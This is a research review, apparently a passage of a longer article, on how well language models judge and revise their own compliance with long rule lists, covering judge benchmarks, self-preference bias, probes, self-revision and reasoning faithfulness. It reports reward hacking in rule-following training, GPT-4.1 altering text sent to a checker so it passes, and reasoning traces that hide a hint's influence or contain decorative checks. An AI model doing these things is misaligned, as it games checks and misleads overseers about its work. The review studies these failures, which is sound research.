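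Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, had the same problem when they trained a model to judge rule-following. An early version struggled with length but did well on other rules that a program can check. The researchers therefore measured the relevant passages with short programs and gave the results to the model writing the training examples. Of all the steps they used to clean up those examples, this one improved the finished judge the most on average.

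### How accurate are model judges?

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 842 prompts that average 5.4 rules each and 6,011 answers from 16 models. The researchers used existing program checks where there were any. For the other prompts, two students judged each answer independently, and a third person made spot checks and settled disagreements. The models followed about 75% of the rules. A separate group of people then judged the answers to provide a human score.

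The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The score for broken rules is high only if the judge flags most of the violations and most of its flags are correct. The score for kept rules works the same way.

| Judge | Kept rules | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
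| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The scores for kept rules make the judges look better than they are. A judge that marked every rule as kept would score about 0.85 on kept rules, as high as Llama 3.3 70B, and zero on broken ones.

Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score of 0.68 doesn't give its hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. If it misses as many violations as it wrongly reports, it would catch about 68% of broken rules and flag about 11% of kept ones. If the 40-rule email broke four rules, the model would raise about three correct flags and four false ones. On the same assumption, people would do only slightly better, catching 74% of broken rules and flagging 9% of kept ones. The students who labelled the answers often disagreed at first, so part of the difficulty lies in the rules themselves.

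Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are about a year old, and newer models probably do better. But answers from stronger models were also harder for the judges in *IF-RewardBench* to assess, so a better model may have to check for subtler mistakes in its own work.

Judges were most accurate on rules about numbers and format. They were least accurate, and furthest behind people, on rules about style and about whether the text suited a particular situation. Conditional rules and rules about the order of several steps were harder than simple requirements, and longer lists also lowered accuracy.

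Judges probably did well on numbers, despite GPT-4o's apparent trouble with counting, because many newer judges write a reasoning trace, where they can count before giving a verdict. The tests in *IF-CRITIC* included 454 Chinese prompts whose rules a program can check. On broken rules, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, which both reason first, scored about 0.90, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen 2.5 72B scored below 0.60. On three other sets of prompts, labelled by people, Gemini 3 Pro's scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. In *IF-RewardBench*, switching off GLM-4.6's reasoning reduced the agreement between its ranking of answers and the human labels by a third.

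A strong reasoning model should therefore notice most emails that exceed a word limit, though a word counter would be more reliable. The model is more likely to miss a cold tone.

### Does the verdict on a rule depend on the rest of the list?

People usually ask a model to check its text against the whole list at once. On short lists, this is about as accurate as checking one rule at a time. In *IF-CRITIC*, where the lists averaged about five rules or fewer, most models with reasoning traces did slightly better judging all the rules together, while the others did slightly better judging one rule at a time. The average scores differed by less than three points out of 100.

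Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 rules. The judges assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, first against each rule in a separate request and then against all 57 in one request, where they had to give a verdict on every rule. Depending on the judge, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules. In nearly all of these cases, the judge was less likely to call a rule broken when it saw that rule within the full list.

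In one exchange, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it was given the whole list.

Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on the whole list with its verdicts on the individual rules. A judge that finds an exchange breaks one rule should also find that it breaks the list. The verdicts were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

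Some of this growth would happen by chance. If a judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule 2% of the time, 57 separate checks will report at least one violation in 68% of flawless texts. But random errors can't explain why the verdicts on individual rules shifted so consistently towards leniency.

Leniency isn't always a mistake, and the study had no correct answers to measure it against. Many of the largest changes involved vague style rules, such as being warm, creative or concise. A judge given only the rule "be warm" might fault a plain factual reply that is fine in light of the other rules. Leniency is harder to defend for the melatonin answer, or for rules that OpenAI treats as overriding others. Liao and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which separate judgments gave better results than joint ones.

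The judge's overall verdicts almost always agreed with its rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response. A self-check of the 40-rule email could therefore end with a conclusion that matches its ticks, even though many of the ticks would change if the model considered those rules alone.

Telling the judge to go through the rules one by one helped only some models. When the prompt asked only whether an exchange broke the list, several judges appeared not to check every rule. Gemma 4 31B, for example, usually checked only the rules that seemed most likely to have been broken. Requiring a written verdict on every rule made Olmo 3 32B, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent, but it made Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent.

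Two other remedies did better, at least for Gemma 4 31B. Training it to match its own separate verdicts reduced the share of inconsistent exchanges from 71% to 38%. In another experiment, a program used Gemma to rewrite the rules, adding exemptions and stating which rules took priority. The two best versions changed 18% and 21% of exchanges from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Whoever writes a list can add such priorities without training the model, but doing so may change what the list requires.

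### Are models more lenient with their own text?

Most of these judges assessed text written by other models. Checking its own text may be harder for a model, because a misunderstanding that led it to break a rule can also stop it from noticing the violation.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and each other's answers on rules that programs could check. They calculated how often each judge wrongly passed a broken rule, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 2 means that the judge misses violations twice as often in its own answers as in theirs.

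On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most ratios were below 1.2, and the paper counts only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, with an error range of about 0.5 to 2.5. So for rules like "use no commas", models seem at most slightly more lenient with their own text.

The results were very different for computer programs, where each rule was a test that the program had to pass and the judge had to decide whether it would. GPT-5 missed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for GPT-oss-120B and between 1.7 and 1.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a few models showed no bias.

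One possible explanation is that strong models make mistakes that any judge would find hard to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so much of its apparent bias may have come from its mistakes being hard to spot.

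More reasoning did not remove the bias. On IFEval, turning on reasoning, even at low effort, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts from 84% to 92%, but its bias ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6.

A model may pass its own mistakes because it recognises its own writing and favours it. In the programming test, nine open models had an average ratio of 1.9 for programs they correctly identified as their own, and 0.7 for those they did not. A model may also misread a problem, write a program that fits the misreading, and then judge the program by the same misreading. This would help explain why the bias was so much larger for programs than for IFEval's simple rules, which leave less room for misunderstanding.

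*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In it, Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to write something with a given property, then asked the same models whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept, but only 0.60 when they had to list several examples. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, then answered that the example did not have all of them.

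Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. Agreement may mean that a model has made the same error twice. The evidence is limited because the pattern appeared only across models, and there were only ten. Within a single model, greater agreement on a topic did not predict more mistakes on that topic. The study also can't show whether models are more lenient with themselves than with others, because the models judged only their own text and some may tend to say yes.

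Other judges can help, but only partly. In the programming test, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4. Someone with the 40-rule email could also have another company's model check it, especially against rules that are open to interpretation. But models also make some of the same mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at rules that every model had broken, the five judges still tended to wrongly pass the same ones.

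### Signals inside the model

A model's stated verdict might not reflect everything it has registered about a text. Researchers look for further information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The most common kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

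probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Researchers record *h* for many texts with known labels. They choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict those labels, then test the probe on new texts. None of this changes the model. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) described a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%. It noted that few researchers had yet applied such methods to instruction-following.

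Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, found that a weighted combination of the numbers in a model's internal representation of the prompt predicted whether the answer would follow the rule. The prediction carried over well to new writing tasks, but not to types of rule missing from the training data. A probe trained to make this prediction for some of an email's rules might therefore work for a new email under the same rules but fail when someone adds a different kind of rule. The weighted combination was also more closely related to how the prompt was worded than to how difficult the task or the rule was.

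This makes it unlikely that the probe was detecting a general signal that a text breaks a rule. It also made its prediction from the prompt, before the model had written an answer, whereas a self-check has to find faults in a finished draft.

Heo and colleagues then shifted the model's internal activity along this direction. This made the model follow rules more often than random shifts did, and they report no loss of quality. They did not test whether the shift also changes how the model judges its own text.

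A model's internal signals are also limited as a way to detect violations. In a companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), Heo and colleagues found that existing methods of estimating a model's uncertainty performed poorly on subtle violations. Using the model's internal activity helped somewhat but was still inadequate in more complex cases.

Asking the model can even work better than probing it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict which of five ingredients, including sugar and soy sauce, a model would avoid when it wrote about a dish. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, and the model's own answers about what it would use were right 87.8% of the time. The model evidently had information that the probes failed to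 extract. As in the experiment by Heo and colleagues, the predictions were about text the model had not yet written.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can find

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains certain information, but *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model may not use it. For example, a probe might detect from a model's activity whether an email contains an exclamation mark, because the model has to represent punctuation to process the text. The model still may not compare this information with rule 17, which bans exclamation marks, when it writes its verdict. The probe learned from labelled examples which numbers in the activity to look at, but the model may never have learned to connect those numbers with the rule.

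A probe may also be detecting something else, such as prompt length, which can predict failures if longer prompts lead to more of them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses a model's activity before it answers to predict whether it will succeed, therefore includes for comparison a predictor that uses only the number of words in the prompt. A probe for broken rules would need similar comparisons, because longer emails have more places to break a rule.

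What the probe is trained to predict also matters. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a program is correct and another to predict whether the model's verdict on the program is correct. Both probes use the model's activity just before it gives that verdict. Another of the paper's methods looks for a consistent difference in the model's activity between working and faulty programs written for the same problem.

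Researchers could do the same with emails by planting violations and training a probe to tell the edited emails from the originals. They would then change the signal the probe found and ask the model whether the email broke the rule. If the probe worked but changing the signal didn't affect the model's answer, the model would probably be registering the violation without using that signal in its check.

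## Does telling a model to check and revise its answer help?

A model that finds a broken rule still has to fix it without breaking another. In the earlier estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, checking a 40-rule email that broke four rules produced about three correct flags and four false ones. If nine in ten repairs succeed and one in five edits prompted by a false flag breaks a rule, the revised email would break about two rules. If the draft had broken only one rule, the revised email would break slightly more than one, because the check would still produce about four false flags. These repair rates are made up, but at any similar rates, revision helps a poor draft more than a good one and can make a good one worse.

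### The early dispute

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model comments on its own answer and then revises it. They reported improvements on various tasks. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems, such as school mathematics questions, unless they got good outside feedback.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, give three reasons why the dispute over whether models can improve their answers by revising them stayed open. Most tests used mathematics or programming, few controlled how much feedback the model got, and models with reasoning traces arrived later. Those models may already have done much of the useful checking before a user asks for a revision. Revision still helps with some mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to problems from AIME 2024, an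 American mathematics competition, but it gained only 0.8 points over five turns on Lee and colleagues' broader test.

### Planning, checking again and trying again

Vasileva's study of mixed rules, described earlier, also tested three possible remedies for long lists, each on three models.

Vasileva found that telling models to plan their text before writing it made no difference, compared with prompts that allowed the same amount of output but didn't ask for a plan. Given a list of eight rules, models followed about 64% of them in both cases, according to the fitted curves. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 wrote a plan every time, so they weren't ignoring the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one only 56% of the time, and it gained more from a larger output allowance than from planning.

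Vasileva sent three models their own answers to check and revise, and two of them improved. The share of answers that followed every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. According to Vasileva, a second pass fixes answers that only just failed, so the least reliable models gain most. That fits DeepSeek's result, but GPT-5.5 was more reliable than Claude and still gained more. DeepSeek may also have improved partly because the second pass gave it a new output allowance in which to finish its answer. The figures are approximate because some second-pass requests failed.

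The last remedy was to try again from scratch. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick answered each prompt five times, and Vasileva counted a success if any of the five answers followed every rule. At the list length where retrying helped most, the success rate rose by 22 to 24 points. It would have risen by 51 to 54 points if the five answers had succeeded or failed independently of each other, so the actual gain was a little over two-fifths of that.

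### Why another try often fails too

If a model has a probability *p* of following every rule in one try, and its tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* were 30% on every prompt, at least one of five tries would succeed 83% of the time. But a model can also average 30% by getting one prompt in ten right every time, getting four in ten right half the time, and never getting the other five right. At least one of five tries would then succeed on only 49% of prompts, and more tries could not raise that above 50%.

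Vasileva's results look more like this uneven case. The models nearly always wrote five different answers to a prompt, but the new answers failed again. If a model doesn't treat "you should have it by Friday" as promising a delivery date, it could write five quite different versions of the email, each with some form of that sentence. Its self-check would probably pass all five for the same reason.

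Trying again also requires a way to recognise the good answer. Vasileva's programs could do that, but someone with five drafts of an email would have to check them all or rely on a model judge that sometimes picks the wrong one.

### Can reasoning first make things worse?

To check its work in a reasoning trace, a model has to reason before it answers, and in some older models reasoning first made rule-following worse. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers when told to reason step by step. It used two tests, IFEval and ComplexBench, which has more complex instructions and some rules that depend on others. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. The table shows per-rule rates for five of these models, and the results of a self-reflection prompt that told the model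 to evaluate and adjust its reasoning and draft.

| Model | IFEval: direct | Reasoning first | With self-reflection | ComplexBench: direct | Reasoning first | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 66.9% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
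| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 49.1% |

Li and colleagues read the answers to find out what had changed. Reasoning helped with formats and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful, such as a translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. They also found that models attended less to the rules while writing an answer if they had reasoned first.

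On IFEval, 10 of 13 models did better with the self-reflection prompt than with reasoning alone, but only 7 did better than when they answered without reasoning. On ComplexBench, the prompt made most models worse. A trained classifier that decided when the model should reason helped more consistently. Scores with the classifier were mostly close to those for direct answers, so it probably helped largely by skipping the reasoning.

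This harm seems to have mostly disappeared in newer models. *AdvancedIF* compared four models with full and minimal reasoning on its human-written prompts. Full reasoning raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 61% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 58% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 76% to 78% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 75% either way. Those models date from 2025. Vasileva's planning test included models from 2026 and also found no consistent harm from planning first. This may be partly because newer models learn to reason in training, while most of the models that Li and colleagues tested reasoned because the prompt told them to. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning lowered its score by less than one point on either test.

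### Is the hard part finding the fault or fixing it?

RefineBench, the test by Lee and colleagues, separates the two. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from South Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average, which the model doesn't see when it first answers. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 criteria and judged 96% appropriate. GPT-4.1 judged which criteria each answer met, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

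Models then had up to four chances to revise. In one version, they got no help and could stop when they were satisfied. In another, they got the full checklist but weren't told which criteria they had failed. In the guided version, they were told the criteria they had failed. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Revised without help | Revised with the checklist | Revised with failed criteria named |
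|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not reported | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not reported | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Without help, none of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points from revising their answers, and many got worse. Law was a partial exception, with a gain of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer improved its answers overall but didn't make it much better at revising them. DeepSeek-R1 used 70% fewer reasoning tokens for revising than for its first answer. Between its second and third drafts, 19% of results went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right.

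Gemini's scores show roughly where revision fails. Out of 100 answers, about five still failed after the model was told which criteria it had missed. Another 19 failed when it had the checklist but had to find its own faults, and about 44 more failed only when it had no checklist. Fixing known faults was therefore by far the smallest of Gemini's difficulties. Llama 3.1 70B had more trouble with this, and 30 of its answers still failed after it was told what was wrong.

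Similarly, when Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the criteria in their feedback, models handled those well but still struggled with the rest.

The checklist probably helped partly by revealing information about the answer. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists with the help of models that were given a reference answer, so some criteria may have contained part of the solution. The guided scores could also be somewhat too high because GPT-4.1 both reported the faults and judged whether the model had fixed them.

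Someone with a 40-rule email has already given the model its checklist, so they can't get the large gain that comes from revealing the criteria. This may be why Vasileva's second pass helped so much less than the checklist did in RefineBench. The second pass gave the models no new information, although sending the list again can help a little by restating the rules. The model still lacks a reliable list of the rules its draft breaks.

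### Criticising one rule at a time

In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) split the check into steps. A model first writes an answer, then breaks the request into separate rules. A critic model describes any rules the answer breaks, and the first model uses that description to revise the answer. This repeats until the critic finds no broken rules or the process reaches a set limit. If the critic finds nothing wrong with the first answer, the model leaves it unchanged, which avoids some of the needless edits that an open request to "improve this" can prompt.

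They tested the method on IFEval and on RealInstruct, a set of 302 requests that people sent to AI assistants, with an average of 3.5 rules each. One request was for a mean, funny post about humanity with no hashtags, and four models, including GPT-4, added hashtags. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the table shows how much the method increased the share of answers that followed every rule. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

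| What the method used | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own breakdown of the rules, weak feedback | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| A correct breakdown of the rules, weak feedback | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Stronger feedback | 22.0% | 33.8% |

With the stronger feedback, Mistral did better than GPT-4 on both tests. The same model did the revising throughout, so most of the improvement came from better information about the faults. Ferraz and colleagues also found that Mistral was a poor judge of whether answers followed the rules, and that training it to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's judgments improved it but didn't make it reliable. Someone with a numbered list of rules has already separated the requirements correctly, but still needs a good way to judge whether an answer meets each one.

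### Programs that name the fault

Code can replace the model as critic for some rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called NSVIF, which writes a short program to test each rule in a prompt about things like length, keywords or structure, and asks a model to judge each rule about tone or topic. It then reports which rules the answer broke and how.

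Su and colleagues tested whether the detail in these reports mattered, using nine prompts, with 2 to 10 rules each, that GPT-4.1 had failed. With NSVIF's full reports, the model fixed all nine answers in fewer than five rounds. When told only that the answer had failed, it fixed five in fewer than three rounds and one after 11, but the other three were still wrong after 15. The hardest rules to fix were total word count and tone. Nine prompts are too few to give a dependable success rate, and NSVIF itself decided when an answer was fixed. But the three remaining failures are what one would expect if the model couldn't find its mistakes without more detail.

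Program checks can still go wrong if a model sends the text to the program. In a larger test of 820 answers, NSVIF wrongly accepted 23 because GPT-4.1 had changed them to versions that followed the rules when sending them to the checking programs.

A model can also run the checks itself before it answers. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a small set of checking programs and encouraged it to run at least one on its draft. Its accuracy on IFBench, a test of rule-following, rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. The gains in mathematics, programming and calling software functions were only 1.6 to 6.6 points, perhaps because a failed rule check makes it clearer what to change.

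This is a much larger gain than Vasileva's second pass gave the stronger models, but the conditions were more favourable. A separate model had written and refined the programs using GPT-4.1's answers to the same benchmark, labelled right or wrong. Someone starting a new list would have no such examples, though they wouldn't need any for many rules, such as a word limit on emails, which a program can check by counting.

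### Training on checked rules

Developers can use the same kind of check to train a model, so it breaks fewer rules in its first draft. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, did this with program checks. They suspected that models had become good at IFEval's rules in particular, so they built IFBench, whose 58 types of rule all differ from IFEval's 25. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain matters more to someone with an unusual list,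 because the model had not practised those rules. Training with up to five or six rules per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the tests used at most three.

But the training made general answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of overall answer quality, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should lower its prices, and required certain words, highlighted phrases and a length of at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never answered the question. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

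Adding a second reward for overall quality brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6. But the IFBench score was then only 30%, so most of the improvement on new rules was lost.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, measured reward hacking directly with a set of trap prompts. One example asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a model can satisfy a simple program check by returning exactly "<<title>>". They kept the trap prompts out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid them. A small Qwen model trained using only program checks took this kind of shortcut on as many as 66% of the prompts.

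They added a model judge to check whether the answer does what the user wanted, and rewarded only answers that passed both checks. They report that this reduced the rate of hacking from 14.5% to 7.6%. The small Qwen model still improved on IFEval, from 73% to 84% of prompts, and its general abilities didn't suffer. A version trained without the extra judge reached 90% on IFEval but cheated often, so a worse model can score higher on a program-checked test. The empty code blocks in Vasileva's study resemble this cheating, although Vasileva doesn't trace them to training.

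*AdvancedIF* used a model judge so that training could also reward following rules on tone and style. The judge, which was trained on human assessments, scored each answer against a list of criteria written for its prompt. The training included extra criteria to discourage reward hacking. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the paper's own test by 6.7 points. This approach covers more of the rules that people write for work, but the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

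### Revising the 40-rule email

In the earlier example with four hard rules on length and layout, each followed 80% of the time, about 40% of the emails were flawless. If an unaided second pass finds a quarter of the broken length and layout rules and fixes 90% of those, the share of flawless emails rises to 49%. If a program finds all of them and the model again fixes 90%, the share rises to 89%. Both figures assume that the edits break nothing else. The model is equally good at fixing faults in both cases, so the whole difference comes from finding them.

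A program, which a model can write, should therefore check the rules on length, forbidden words, required phrases and layout. It should report failures as specifically as possible, since "The email has 231 words and the limit is 200" gives the model more information than "rule 4 failed". The program should receive the email directly, without a model copying it out, and should test every rule again after each revision, because shortening the email may remove a phrase that another rule requires.

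The remaining rules, such as "use a warm tone" or "never promise a delivery date", need a model judge or a person to check them. It is worth asking the judge about each rule separately and having it quote any sentence that breaks the rule. The quotation shows the model where to edit and lets a person quickly see whether the complaint is a false alarm. If the judge finds no violations, the draft should stay as it is.

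If a model still breaks a rule after three or four rounds of specific feedback, more rounds are unlikely to help. The model may be misreading the rule, or the rule may conflict with another on the list, and either way the person who wrote the list has to change it. Someone should also read the finished text, since a reply to a customer can have the required subject line, greeting and three bullet points without answering the customer's question.

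## Do the checking steps in a model's reasoning affect its answer?

Suppose a model drafts the 40-rule email in its reasoning trace and then writes, "Let me check rule 23, no forbidden words. Good." Someone reading the trace can't tell whether the model compared the draft with the rule. It may have done so, and would have rewritten any sentence that contained a forbidden word. Or it may write that line under any draft, because it learned from training that reasoning usually includes lines like it.

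A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the hint's influence is stated in the trace, or by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

### Does the trace admit what influenced the answer?

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They gave models prompts with added features that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the added features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models with reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

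Young extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from general exams and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the trace as giving the hint as a reason in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to cite the hint than smaller ones.

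DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge may have applied a looser standard. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) classifies the same 10,276 traces with two other methods. A keyword search alone rated 74% of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three model judges for the traces with no keyword match raised this to 83%. The table compares this combined method with Claude Sonnet 4's judgments.

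| Source of the hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords and the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an admission. A model might write that the professor favours B, work through the question, and arrive at B. Its trace then mentions the hint without admitting that the hint decided the answer. Young doesn't treat either method as the correct one, and concludes that scores from studies with different classifiers can't be meaningfully compared. That applies to the 39% and 75%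 for DeepSeek-R1.

Hint tests are also of limited use for judging self-checks. They can show that a trace left out something important, but not whether a step in the trace had any effect. To test that, researchers have to change the step.

### What happens when researchers alter a step?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning traces of Claude models, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them. According to Young, the effect on the models' answers varied greatly from task to task.

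Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, went further and scored every step separately. They stopped the model after a step, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with its full trace. Then they changed the numbers in that step by up to 3 and measured the probability again. They made this comparison with the earlier steps intact, and repeated it with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The score combines the two effects:

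score = ½ × ( |*a* − *b*| + |*c* − *d*| )

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities with the step intact and altered when the earlier steps are intact, and *c* and *d* are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose *a* is 98%, *b* is 97%, *c* is 60% and *d* is 20%. The step seems to have almost no effect when the earlier steps are intact, because they already support the answer, but it raises the probability by 40 points when they are altered. Its score is 0.205.

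Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. In a version of the paper that includes models from 2026, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for MATH, a set of competition problems, were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The score does pick out steps that matter, since Nemotron3-Super's accuracy held up well when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones.

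Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression, then worked it out again under the word "Check". Altering the numbers so that the check no longer made sense changed the answer's probability by less than a hundred-billionth.

A model may be right not to react when the numbers in a checking step are changed. If ten sound steps lead to an answer and a garbled check contradicts them, it is reasonable to ignore the check. If the earlier steps are altered instead, a correct check follows many wrong numbers, and the model has no indication of which to trust. A low score shows that the answer didn't depend on the numbers in the checking step, but it isn't enough evidence to call the step fake.

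Zhao and colleagues also tried to switch a step's influence on and off. They averaged the model's internal activity over high-scoring steps, subtracted the average for low-scoring ones, and added the difference to the activity during a chosen step. A small Qwen model had ignored some planted errors in MATH problems and still answered correctly. With the added signal, it followed the error in 50% of these cases, compared with 2% with a random signal of the same size. The researchers also subtracted the signal to try to make the model ignore errors that had misled it. This restored the right answer in 69% of cases, compared with 30% for a random signal. For a Llama model, the figures were 54% and 48%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can be made to use a step than that it can be made to ignore one. Both results come from whichever layer of the model worked best.

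### What does a model write after it has settled on an answer?

If a model has already settled on its answer, the rest of its written reasoning may not affect that answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested for this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At every step, they used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal activity into word probabilities as if the model were about to answer. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, then checked whether the written reasoning had also reached that answer. The two measures agreed at only 62% of steps.

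The most common mismatch was what the paper calls a confabulated step, in which the written reasoning continues but the probability of the answer barely changes. In one puzzle about following connections between points, the probability was above 80% from the first step, yet the trace continued for more than 30 further steps, with text such as "Let me verify by tracing the path".

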